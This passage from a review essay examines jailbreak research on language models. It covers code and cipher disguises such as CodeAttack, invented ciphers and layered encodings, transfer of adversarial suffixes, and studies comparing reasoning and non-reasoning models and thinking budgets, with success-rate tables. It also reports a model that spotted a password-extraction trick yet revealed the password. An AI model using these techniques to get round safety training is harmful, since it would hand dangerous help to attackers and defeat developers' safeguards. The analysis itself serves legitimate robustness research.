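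Neither review shows how well these attacks work on the frontier models of 2026. The newest models Xu and colleagues tested date from early 2025, and Mia and colleagues attacked a small model from 2024. Neither group measured how well prompts found on small open models work on frontier systems. Xu and colleagues tested transfer only to open models of 27 billion parameters or fewer, and some of the prompts came from stronger models. PAIR's prompts often worked better on the model they were transferred to than on the one they were made for, probably because the second model was easier to break.

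Mia and colleagues say that suffixes transfer less well to models with a different design, to closed models and to those with strong safety training. Transfer can fail even within a model family. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a suffix made on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 worked on 45.5% of the 22 requests used to make it, but on none of them with the 9-billion-parameter version. A suffix made on a small Qwen3 model fell from 45.5% to 9.1%, or two requests, on a larger one. These tests used a different search method from GCG, and Huang and colleagues showed with GPT-4o that a better objective can produce attacks that transfer.

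An attacker model can learn from the hosted model's replies, so it doesn't depend on attacks transferring from another model. But the company that hosts the model can see every failed attempt.

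## Attacks that use code and ciphers

Programming attacks hide the harmful request, so the model has to reconstruct it, for example by joining fragments of text or reversing a cipher. By contrast, an adversarial suffix leaves the request readable, and most role-play prompts still state it somewhere in ordinary words.

People use "code attack" for two kinds of request. In the first, the user wants an ordinary answer and uses code only to disguise the question, for example by asking a newspaper's crossword chatbot for a database table of clues and solutions. This tests whether the model recognises a familiar question in an unfamiliar form. In the second, the user wants a harmful program, such as one that enters the newspaper's prize crossword a thousand times under false names. This kind of request may have no disguise at all, and it tests whether the model can tell what the program is for.

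### Splitting, filling in and encoding

The simplest disguise splits a request into variables, which are named containers for text. A user might store "today's cross" in one variable and "word answers" in another, then ask the chatbot to respond to the two joined together. The model has to look up each variable, join the pieces in order and read the result as a question. Safety training may have covered the full sentence many times, but the prompt never contains it in one piece.

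Another attack disguises a harmful request as a program or table to complete, where the missing contents are the answer. The subject may still be readable, but the model has to work out what information is missing. Standard safety training pairs a harmful request with a refusal in ordinary language, according to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026). A model trained this way has seen few examples of half-finished tables that it should leave empty. Adversa AI tried a database version of this attack on the seven chatbots it tested. Its post describes two of them as vulnerable in one place, but lists four in the summary table.

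A cipher changes the text itself. If each letter becomes the next one in the alphabet, CLUE becomes DMVF. To read DMVF, the model must have learned the rule or follow an explanation of it, and then decode each letter. Like Base64 text, a string such as DMVF looks nothing like the requests in normal safety training. *MetaCipher* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) collects 21 ciphers of four kinds. Some replace letters, some rearrange them, some point to words in another text, and some describe a word without using it, as a crossword clue does.

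### CodeAttack and its successors

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) argued in *CodeAttack* that ciphers may look stranger to people than to models, because the encoded text keeps much of the original's meaning. They expected code to take a model further from its safety training than ciphers would. Their attack gave the model an unfinished program that contained the harmful request, a function for rebuilding it, and an empty list for the answer. The model processed the request only as a step in completing the program.

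The tests covered eight models and AdvBench's 520 requests, with one try each. GPT-4 graded the answers and agreed with a majority of human reviewers 95% of the time. The program stored the request in one of three ways: as a whole sentence, word by word, or word by word in reverse order. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for six of the models and the average for all eight.

| Model | Whole sentence | Word by word | Reverse order |
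|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Average of all eight | 51% | 68% | 78% |

The paper's main claim, that CodeAttack got past every model's safeguards more than 80% of the time, depends on counting only the most successful of the attack's three versions for each model. Even then, the rate for one version of GPT-4 is exactly 80%.

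GPT-4 and Claude 2 became much more vulnerable as the request looked less like a sentence, which is consistent with mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives may also have contributed. When Ren and colleagues put a harmless sorting program before the attack, its success rate on Claude 2 rose from 36% to 54%, possibly because the extra code strengthened the model's tendency to continue writing code. This evidence is weak because the test used only 50 requests.

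In another variation, the researchers described the decoding step in a comment instead of providing a function. GPT-4 and Claude 2 then often replaced the harmful task with a harmless one, such as listing healthy eating habits, and completed that. They had apparently decoded the request and recognised it as harmful, so the original version can't have succeeded only by hiding the meaning.

Later models do better against CodeAttack. *CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) reran it on eight models from 2024 and 2025 and found an average success rate of 28%. The paper also tested a new attack in which another model writes a new unfinished program for each request and revises it after a failure, up to five times.

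| Model | CodeAttack | CodeMimicry, up to five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 6% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 90% |

The fall in success rates since 2024 is partly due to differences between tests. Xu and colleagues ran CodeAttack on HarmBench requests and measured success rates of 33% for o1-mini, 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 80% for Qwen3 235B. Their figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is twice Liang and colleagues' figure. They also measured 49.5% for GPT-3.5, far below the 84–94% that Ren and colleagues had reported, although GPT-3.5 is no newer than the models in that earlier test.

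The gap between the two columns suggests that developers have taught models to resist the old template more than the whole class of attack. Extra tries can't explain all of it, since CodeMimicry succeeded on 75.5% of requests at the first attempt. Liang and colleagues blame a "safety generalization lag", meaning that models have become better at coding faster than they have learned to refuse harmful requests in code. But code is only part of the explanation. In their tests, removing the wording that discouraged GPT-4o from refusing cut the success rate from 90% to 32%. Much of the attack's strength therefore came from that wording, a technique that Wei and colleagues had tested in plain English in 2023.

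Disguising an attack as code can make it less likely to succeed once a developer knows to look for the disguise. In *Fair ASR* (2026), removing the code-style wrapping from an attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the attack's success rate from 46% to 57%, partly because the service's filter blocked fewer of the prompts.

### How ability removes accidental protection

A disguised request succeeds only if the model recovers its meaning and then answers it. Leaving aside lucky guesses, we can write this as

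ASR = share of requests decoded × share of decoded requests answered

A weak model can have a low ASR without refusing anything, because it often fails to decode the requests. If a stronger model decodes every request but is no more likely to refuse them, its ASR will be higher. The stronger model stays safe only if its safety training applies to the decoded meaning as well as to the words in the prompt.

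Chen and colleagues' grader records "wrong decryption" separately from refusal. A model that misreads the cipher may explain how to bake bread when the user asked about something dangerous. A study that counts this only as a failed attack overstates the model's safety.

Older results suggest that some models were protected by accident, because they failed to understand the disguised request. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed safe from Base64 because it couldn't read it. CodeAttack's success rate against Llama 2 7B dropped from 88% to 54% when the words came in reverse order, because the model often mistook the first word it saw for the whole task. When the program held the request as a whole sentence, the success rate was 40% against Llama 2 70B and 93% against CodeLlama 70B, which is the same model with further training on code. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference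 to CodeLlama's better coding skills, but the further training may also have weakened its refusals in general.

*Three Minds, One Legend* (Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for both factors. The study gave OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini 1,583 harmful requests in nine ciphers, one cipher at a time. The model decoded about 98% or more of the requests in eight of them, but only 45% in the Vigenère cipher, where the size of the shift changes from letter to letter. It gave harmful answers to 15% of all Vigenère requests, the lowest rate of the nine. If all of those answers followed a correct decoding, o4-mini answered about a third of the Vigenère requests it could decode, compared with 27% for a simple letter shift. A model that decoded Vigenère perfectly and refused no more often would have an ASR of about 34%, more than double the measured rate.

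Differences in safety training between models can outweigh differences in decoding skill. Xu and colleagues also tested CipherChat, an attack that writes requests in a cipher and includes encoded examples. It worked on 9.5% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 40% with the much stronger DeepSeek-V3, as expected if better decoding makes a model more vulnerable. But its highest success rate was 68%, on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, and its lowest was 0.5%, on the reasoning model o1-mini.

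Developers could add common ciphers to their safety training, but an attacker can invent new ones. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) points out that earlier encoding attacks depended on the target already knowing the code. Its attack instead teaches the model randomly generated ciphers within the prompt. By trying several ciphers for each request, it reached an ASR of 86.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that newer frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can also learn an invented cipher from a prompt, and that their refusals weaken or disappear when they use it. To stop such attacks, a model has to base its refusals on what the decoded text means.

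### Whether models recognise what they decode

A reasoning model may be able to recognize a harmful request hidden in code or a cipher, because it can restate the decoded request in plain words in its thinking trace. In an example published by OpenAI, a user encoded a request for help hiding payments from the police and told o1 not to print the decoded message. o1 decoded it in its trace anyway, identified the attempted trick, checked the request against OpenAI's policy and refused.

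OpenAI chose that example, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Chen and colleagues tested more broadly, trying each of their 21 ciphers once on 520 requests with 12 models, including four reasoning models. The attacks succeeded much less often on three of the reasoning models (o1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's QwQ-32B) than on the non-reasoning models, but this was not true of the fourth, DeepSeek-R1. For every non-reasoning model, at least one cipher worked on more than 93% of the requests, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a later experiment, failed attacks on Gemini mostly ended in refusals, which suggests that it was not simply failing to decode the requests.

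Chen and colleagues think the reasoning models decoded the requests in their traces and then rejected them. They did not test this explanation, and the models came from different companies with different safety training. The result for R1 suggests that a trace alone isn't enough to make a model reject encoded requests.

The o4-mini results also seem encouraging. With every cipher except Vigenère, the model could read nearly all the requests but gave harmful answers to only 16–27%. The prompts also put each request inside a fictional frame, so the ciphers may not have caused all of those harmful answers.

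Results are much less encouraging when requests have several layers of encoding. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose thinking can be switched on or off, on 125 requests encoded with one to six ciphers in succession. Thinking seemed to help the model resist when there was one cipher, but attacks using two or more succeeded more often with thinking on.

| Ciphers applied, thinking on | Requests decoded | ASR |
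|---|---|---|
| One | 98.0% | 1.6% |
| Two | 99.4% | 53.6% |
| Three | 91.6% | 65.6% |

In the second row of the table, the model decoded almost every request and answered more than half. This doesn't fit the researchers' suggestion that layered ciphers overwhelm a model's reasoning and hide the harmful intent. A better explanation may be that decoding a request and judging it are separate steps, and a long decoding task makes the model more likely to answer without judging the request.

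The jump from 1.6% to 53.6% is probably exaggerated. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues chose the 125 requests because o4-mini had refused them under every cipher used alone, so a single cipher was likely to do badly on Claude as well. This selection can't easily explain the difference between thinking on and off, because both settings were tested on the same requests.

A model that resists one encoding may also still be vulnerable to others. Xu and colleagues measured an ASR of only 0.5% for CipherChat on o1-mini. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Mousetrap, an attack that builds chains of substitutions into a reasoning task and succeeded up to 98% of the time on models that included o1-mini. Even Base64 still has some effect. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 56 jailbreak techniques and found that those using Base64 multiplied the ASR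 of Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, one of the safer models in the study, by 4.4. Most of the Base64 techniques also used other tricks, and role-play was more effective on most models.

*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that if a model can decode an enciphered prompt, a defender can often use a separate check to decode it too and inspect the result.

### When the code is what the user wants

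When a user openly asks for a program, there is nothing to decode, but the same program can be useful or harmful. A program that encrypts every file on a computer could be used to protect a company's records or to hold them for ransom. The code doesn't show who will keep the key or whether the owner agreed. Similarly, a security tester and an attacker may need the same tool for finding open connections on a network. Longer reasoning can't supply these missing facts, just as it can't verify users' claims about who they are. This is one reason for the safety margin around Fable 5.

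Models seem to rely heavily on wording to recognize harmful coding requests. *Breaking the Code* (2025) tested requests for malicious programs with and without openly malicious words. Leaving those words out raised the ASR from 19% to 65% for o1 and from 64% to 92% for DeepSeek-R1.

These increases may reflect poor judgement, if the models failed to see that a program would do harm. They may also reflect missing information, because the researchers knew the purpose of each program, while the models saw only a description that an honest programmer might also have written. To separate these explanations, a test would also need matching requests from legitimate work.

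## Are reasoning models harder to jailbreak than other models?

On February 4, 2025, two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Adversa AI published the test that popularised the three styles of attack. The firm used one prompt for each style and one that mixed styles. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all four prompts. Three of the prompts jailbroke Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, and all four jailbroke DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

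Four prompts are too few to measure how easily a model can be jailbroken. A model that complies with a fifth of all jailbreak prompts still has a 41% chance of resisting four chosen at random. Adversa AI also paired each prompt with a different forbidden request, from making a drug to starting a car without its key, so we can't tell whether the style of attack or the subject of the request affected the results. The success counts are also uncertain, because the post's text and summary table give different figures for the adversarial attack (four successes versus three) and the programming attack.

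The test also can't show whether reasoning helped. Adversa AI chose the seven models as examples of reasoning models, though it was unsure whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one. It had tested older chatbots before, but with a different adversarial prompt. The firm suggested that new Chinese reasoning models had received less safety work than American ones. Google's model doesn't fit that pattern, although it was an experimental version that Google had not yet added to its main Gemini app.

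### More tests of DeepSeek-R1

Other tests confirmed that R1 was easy to jailbreak. In the same week, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on it, and all 50 worked, according to Fortune (2025). If those prompts were a random sample of common jailbreaks, we could be 95% confident that more than 94% of such jailbreaks worked on R1.

*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as o3-mini, but the models themselves may differ by much less. A safeguard rejected 44.8% of the test prompts, apparently before they reached o3-mini. If the rejected prompts were no more dangerous than the rest, the safeguard would explain less than a twofold difference. But it probably stopped the most dangerous prompts, so it may explain much more of the gap.

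*DeepSeek-R1* covers more models, reporting DeepSeek's own tests of R1, V3 and four competing models on the same mix of harmful questions and jailbreak templates. The table shows how each model responded to the jailbreak prompts. Replies not counted in the table were safe answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 29.7% | 25.2% |
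| GPT-4o | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 85.9% | 1.9% |

Of the models in the table, DeepSeek classes only o1 and R1 as reasoning models. o1 has the lowest rate of unsafe answers and R1 has the highest. Yet they did about equally well on a 2024 American school mathematics competition, where o1 solved 79.2% of the problems and R1 solved 79.8%. Skill at reasoning therefore can't explain why o1 was so much harder to jailbreak.

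Some of o1's advantage may come from outside filters and some from caution. When DeepSeek asked the harmful questions directly, o1 refused 50.4% of them, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 3.6%. The two models gave unsafe answers to those direct questions at similar rates (9.0% for o1 and 10.7% for Claude), because Claude usually gave a safe answer instead of refusing.

R1's score also depends on whether the grader reads its thinking trace. On HarmBench, R1 without outside checks got a safety score of 35 out of 100, which rose to 58 when DeepSeek hid the trace, compared with 67 for V3. Many of R1's HarmBench failures involved reproducing copyrighted material such as song lyrics. If the grader also read the trace in the jailbreak test, some of the 85.9% may come from traces that were less safe than the answers.

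DeepSeek rates R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. This rating is fair for direct questions, where R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time and GPT-4o 22.0%, but not for jailbreaks.

### Three matched pairs

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides reasoning, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. To reduce these differences, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, paired each of three reasoning models with a similar non-reasoning model. They used garak, an open-source tool that sends models standard sets of attack prompts called probes. They ran 35 probes, sampled each one three times per model, and counted an attack as successful only if the model fully complied with it.

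Attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others, so Krishna and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models were slightly more robust on average. The results for individual categories differ much more.

| Category | Probes | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play ("Do Anything Now") | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
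| Malware requests | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Script injection | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Tree-of-attacks | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |

The reasoning models did better against openly malicious requests, such as those for malware or scripts that steal data from a web browser. They did much worse against suffixes and tree-of-attacks.

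Their small overall advantage depends on how many probes each category contains. Role-play supplies 17 of the 35, so it makes up almost half of the average, while suffixes and tree-of-attacks together make up only 6%. We can instead give each category the same weight by adding the seven rates, in the order of the table, and dividing by seven:

without reasoning: (37.62 + 67.39 + 84.40 + 33.11 + 49.42 + 7.70 + 30.83) ÷ 7 ≈ 44.4%

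with reasoning: (41.51 + 58.24 + 65.50 + 4.40 + 53.22 + 29.90 + 62.97) ÷ 7 ≈ 45.1%

With this weighting, the reasoning models look slightly less safe. Suffixes and tree-of-attacks now make up 29% of the average, and most of their extra weight comes out of role-play's share, where the two groups differ by only four percentage points.

Neither set of weights is correct, because attackers use whatever works rather than picking probes at random. The three-point difference changes direction depending on the weights, so it is not good evidence that either group is safer. The published totals are also hard to reproduce. Weighting the category rates by the number of probes gives 43.8% with reasoning and 47.2% without.

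Three of the seven categories test something other than jailbreaking as this field usually defines it. The prompt injection probes are designed to override the model's instructions, and the script and control-code probes are designed to make it produce text that could harm other software. In the other four categories, attacks succeeded slightly more often against the reasoning models (46.1%) than against the other models (44.2%), even when every probe counts equally.

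The two largest increases each come from a single probe. All six models' tree-of-attacks rates are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that each is based on about 27 answers. If so, the attack succeeded 22 times against R1 and once against V3. A gap this large is probably not due to chance, but different tree-of-attacks prompts might have produced a larger or smaller one.

### Differences between the pairs

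The three pairs also give conflicting results. In each table cell, the first figure is for the non-reasoning model and the second is for the reasoning model. The equal-weight averages are calculated from Krishna and colleagues' results.

| Pair | Published average | Categories weighted equally | Suffix | Tree-of-attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1% → 34.9% | 38% → 47% | 0% → 47.4% | 3.7% → 81.5% |
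| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and QwQ-32B | 38.8% → 39.1% | 42% → 49% | 0% → 42.3% | 40.7% → 81.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 58.6% → 53.5% | 53% → 39% | 23.1% → 0% | 48.1% → 25.9% |

In the Llama pair, the reasoning model was safer with either set of weights and resisted the two attacks that the other reasoning models handled worst. Krishna and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may be vulnerable to suffixes because they try to interpret everything in the prompt, but the Llama result shows that this vulnerability is not inevitable. Kim and colleagues' experiment with a small model suggested that writing a reasoning trace before answering gives some protection against suffixes.

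Each pair also differs in ways other than reasoning. Alibaba built Qwen2.5-Coder for programming, which may be why it complied with 88.6% of the malware requests, compared with 61.7% for QwQ. In the Llama pair, Meta trained the larger model, and NVIDIA did further training to produce the smaller reasoning model. NVIDIA also employs Galinkin, one of the study's three authors.

V3 and R1 are the closest match, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. But the evidence on them conflicts. In Krishna and colleagues' test, R1's average attack success rate was slightly lower than V3's, and role-play prompts worked on both about 26% of the time. In DeepSeek's own test, jailbreaks produced unsafe answers from R1 more than twice as often as from V3. DeepSeek used 2,232 templates, while Krishna and colleagues' role-play prompts came from garak and are variations on a famous prompt that developers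 have had years to train against. The two tests also used different graders and harmful requests.

Later models' resistance to attacks can be just as uneven. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models with the same software and grader. The average success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, but rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% for tree-of-attacks to 94%. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, had the lowest average, 9.1%. Half of the attacks never worked on it, but Mousetrap's chains of substitutions succeeded 82% of the time. A test with more puzzles of that kind would have made the same model look weak, as Galisai and colleagues' literary rewrites did.

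### OpenAI's tests of its own models and Claude

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their safety tests on the other's models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, so the results reflect the models themselves more than most tests of hosted services do. OpenAI (2025) compared four reasoning models (its own o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4) with two that do not reason, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

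One test used 60 forbidden questions from an updated version of StrongREJECT, each in about 20 variations. OpenAI scored the models on the most harmful tenth of the jailbreak attempts:

score = average of (1 − harmfulness) over the worst 10% of attempts

This measure is closer than a plain average to what a persistent attacker would achieve. All four reasoning models were generally robust, though each failed at least a few times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse.

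The two Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap. The grader recognised blunt refusals more easily than replies that steered the user towards something legal, which Claude gave more often. Chouldechova and colleagues had found a similar problem with Claude 2.1.

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were most vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about history, which also worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much of the time. o3 resisted most of these and failed mainly on encoded text and a few rare languages. The Claude models sometimes resisted prompts in rare languages only because they did not understand the languages well, just as weaker models resist ciphers they cannot decode.

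In another test, similar to the newspaper's crossword chatbot, OpenAI told each model to act as a math tutor and never give away the answer, then tried to get it to do so. Far-fetched stories failed against every model, but believable ones worked better. In the most effective prompt, the user calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor reviewing the lesson. It worked on all but one of the seven models and settings tested.

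Here, reasoning models did not consistently do better than models without reasoning. o3 and o4-mini did very well, but so did Sonnet 4 with thinking off, which beat Opus 4 with thinking on by a wide margin. The two best models, o3 and Sonnet 4, had different weaknesses. Appeals to authority or sympathy were more likely to work on o3, while claims that the rules had changed during the conversation were more likely to work on Sonnet 4.

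GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse in the main comparison, but their scores depended on how OpenAI delivered the instructions. OpenAI's models can receive rules in a separate developer message, which Claude models do not have. When OpenAI put the rules there, GPT-4.1's score rose above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Some of the non-reasoning models' weakness therefore came from the test's set-up.

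A third set of prompts was meant to get models to reveal a secret password. In one case, Opus 4 recognised the trick in its trace and wrote that it should not give the password away, but then included the password in its answer.

OpenAI thinks the exercise supports the idea that reasoning improves safety. Its reasoning models did do better than its other models, but the results also reflect the o-series models' special training on OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI had also found some of the test's prompts by attacking its own models, and it warns against drawing broad conclusions.

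### What separates robust reasoning models from weak ones

Later tests found that reasoning models differ from one another far more than they differ, on average, from models that don't reason. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that an updated R1 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for a group of American models. That group consisted of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, all of which can also reason before answering. The announcement is partly political and quotes the US commerce secretary on American dominance in AI, but other tests found a gap in the same direction.

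One of them, *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), used 96 jailbreak prompts and StrongREJECT's scoring. The same version of R1 scored 39.6%, while GPT-5 with a low thinking budget and Claude Sonnet 4, with or without thinking, all scored zero. The difference between 94% and 39.6% for the same model again shows how much the choice of attack and grader affects the result.

DeepSeek's later work made its models better at refusing plain requests but not disguised ones. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three kinds of attack succeeded 98–100% of the time in every subject.

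| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak based on role-play | 100% | 15 minutes |
| A false claim of authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Text that starts the model's reply for it | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The public jailbreak had circulated on social media as an attack on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without any changes. The jailbroken model kept almost all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, so the jailbreak tax gave little protection. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official service for all three attacks. They did not report how many requests they tried or compare V4-Pro with a similar model that does not reason.

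V4-Pro refused every direct request, so a simple shortage of refusal training is unlikely to explain its vulnerability to jailbreaks. Its refusals may instead depend on how a request is presented. This fits mismatched generalisation, and stronger reasoning did not make up for it.

Outside filters explain only some of the differences between hosted services. GPT-OSS 120B has open weights, so anyone can run it without OpenAI's filters, and it still had the lowest average in *Jailbreak Foundry*. A developer's country doesn't determine the result either. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, may resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models it has evaluated, though GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do. The American models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both cheap to jailbreak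 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives one of the clearest measures of how much models differ in their resistance to jailbreaks. The organisation automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding one that covered every subject cost about $58 for Grok 4.5, less than 0.5% of the estimated minimum for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are for the models with their external safeguards in place. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found involved a known type of attack that other developers could already defend against, which suggests that much of the difference comes from how much work each company has put into safety.

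A newer model can be easier to jailbreak than an older one from the same company. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested the same persuasion attacks on three Claude models and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judges called the answer harmful. The attacks worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

Safety training that covers disguised requests, backed up by outside safeguards in hosted services, most likely explains why some reasoning models are harder to jailbreak than others. It would account for why models from the same company often get similar results, and why o1 and R1 could be equally good at mathematics but so different under attack. The evidence is indirect because companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to compare it, and most studies measure only the finished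 product.

### Whether these comparisons isolate reasoning

To measure how reasoning itself affects resistance to jailbreaks, researchers would need to compare two models with the same base and safety training but different reasoning training. None of the comparisons between commercial models meets this standard.

Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 allow a fairly close comparison. DeepSeek tuned one, V3.2-Speciale, for especially long reasoning. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that Speciale gave harmful answers to 11.7% of direct requests and 45.3% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 0.3% and 9.6% for the standard version. This could mean that heavy training on reasoning weakens refusals, but Speciale may also have received less safety training. The standard version can reason too, so the test doesn't compare a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one.

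*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) controls the training more closely, comparing ordinary chat models of up to 14 billion parameters with reasoning models made by reinforcement learning, by training on worked examples, or by imitating a stronger reasoning model. In one of its tests, the reasoning models refused jailbreak prompts more often than the chat models did, but they also refused more harmless prompts. Attacks on them therefore succeeded less often partly because they over-refused. These small models also may not behave like frontier ones.

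Testing the same model with thinking on and off removes most of these differences, because the parameters stay the same. The results are still mixed. Thinking made Grok 4.1 Fast safer in Cisco's test but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet easier to jailbreak with layered ciphers.

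## Does more thinking make the same model harder to jailbreak?

Varying the thinking budget of a single model avoids the training differences that complicate comparisons between models. It is also more informative than switching thinking on and off, because a developer may have trained the two modes on different examples, so the switch can change more than the amount of thinking. Testing several budgets also lets researchers see whether the attack success rate (ASR) falls steadily, levels off or rises as thinking increases.

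### OpenAI's experiments with o1

In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported the first large test of this kind in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much the models reasoned before answering (their inference-time compute). They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what form an attack would take.

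Most of the tasks were artificial, so that it would be clear whether an attack had worked. In one group, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven. This resembles prompt injection more than jailbreaking, but it also tests whether a model keeps following a rule when attacked.

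The attackers used several methods. One filled the prompt with examples of the wrong behaviour for the model to copy. In another, an attacker model had up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. A third, white-box method replaced words with numerical vectors that a program had tuned to produce the wrong answer.

With the copied examples, longer attacks succeeded more often, but the success rate at any given length fell towards zero as the model thought more. The success rate also fell to zero in most settings when the model had to answer a question from a web page containing hostile instructions. More thinking helped against the tuned vectors in nearly every task, but an attacker who could use enough vectors without restriction still succeeded almost every time.

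When the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven, a little thinking raised the attack's success rate, and only further thinking defeated it. Zaremba and colleagues believe that the model at first had too little computation to follow the attacker's instructions. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from Base64 attacks because it could not reliably follow instructions encoded that way.

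Two experiments used real jailbreaks. In the first, the researchers combined 60 forbidden questions from StrongREJECT with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the replies. The models' scores improved almost steadily with more thinking. In the second, 40 human testers attacked o1-preview at five thinking levels without knowing which level they faced. They tried to make it break OpenAI's rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

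| Thinking level | Average attempts per success | Implied chance per attempt | Success of prompts made for other levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 9.1% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 4.4% | 19% |

The third column estimates an attempt's chance of success as one divided by the average number of attempts, which assumes that every attempt at a given level had the same chance. That chance roughly halved between the lowest level and the highest, but it stayed far from zero. The last column probably overstates the benefit of more thinking, because all the prompts tried on level 1 had beaten a model that thought more, while all those tried on level 5 had beaten only models that thought less.

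### Why a clear rule is easier to enforce

Thinking gave little or no protection when the attacker could change the request. In one experiment, an attacker model received a StrongREJECT question and could write any prompt that might draw out relevant information. It succeeded within a few attempts at every thinking level. More thinking also did not help when the researchers rephrased the questions in the past tense and added examples of compliance. That attack succeeded up to 25% of the time, compared with under 5% for the original wording.

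Zaremba and colleagues attribute these results to ambiguity. The attacker model usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which often left a question that OpenAI's policies allow a model to answer. The grader still compared the answer with the original harmful question and recorded a success. In one example, the attacker changed a question about how to plagiarise academic work into one about how people had done so in the past. The target model described general methods such as copying without attribution, and the grader counted this as help with wrongdoing.

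The newspaper's crossword chatbot can illustrate the difference. If the rule is "never state an answer to today's puzzle", the chatbot can use its thinking to solve the clue, compare the solution with its draft reply and remove any match. If the rule is "don't spoil the puzzle", it also has to decide how much help is too much. It could think for an hour about a strong hint and still disagree with the editor. In rough terms:

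measured ASR = mistakes in applying the rule + disagreements with the grader about the rule

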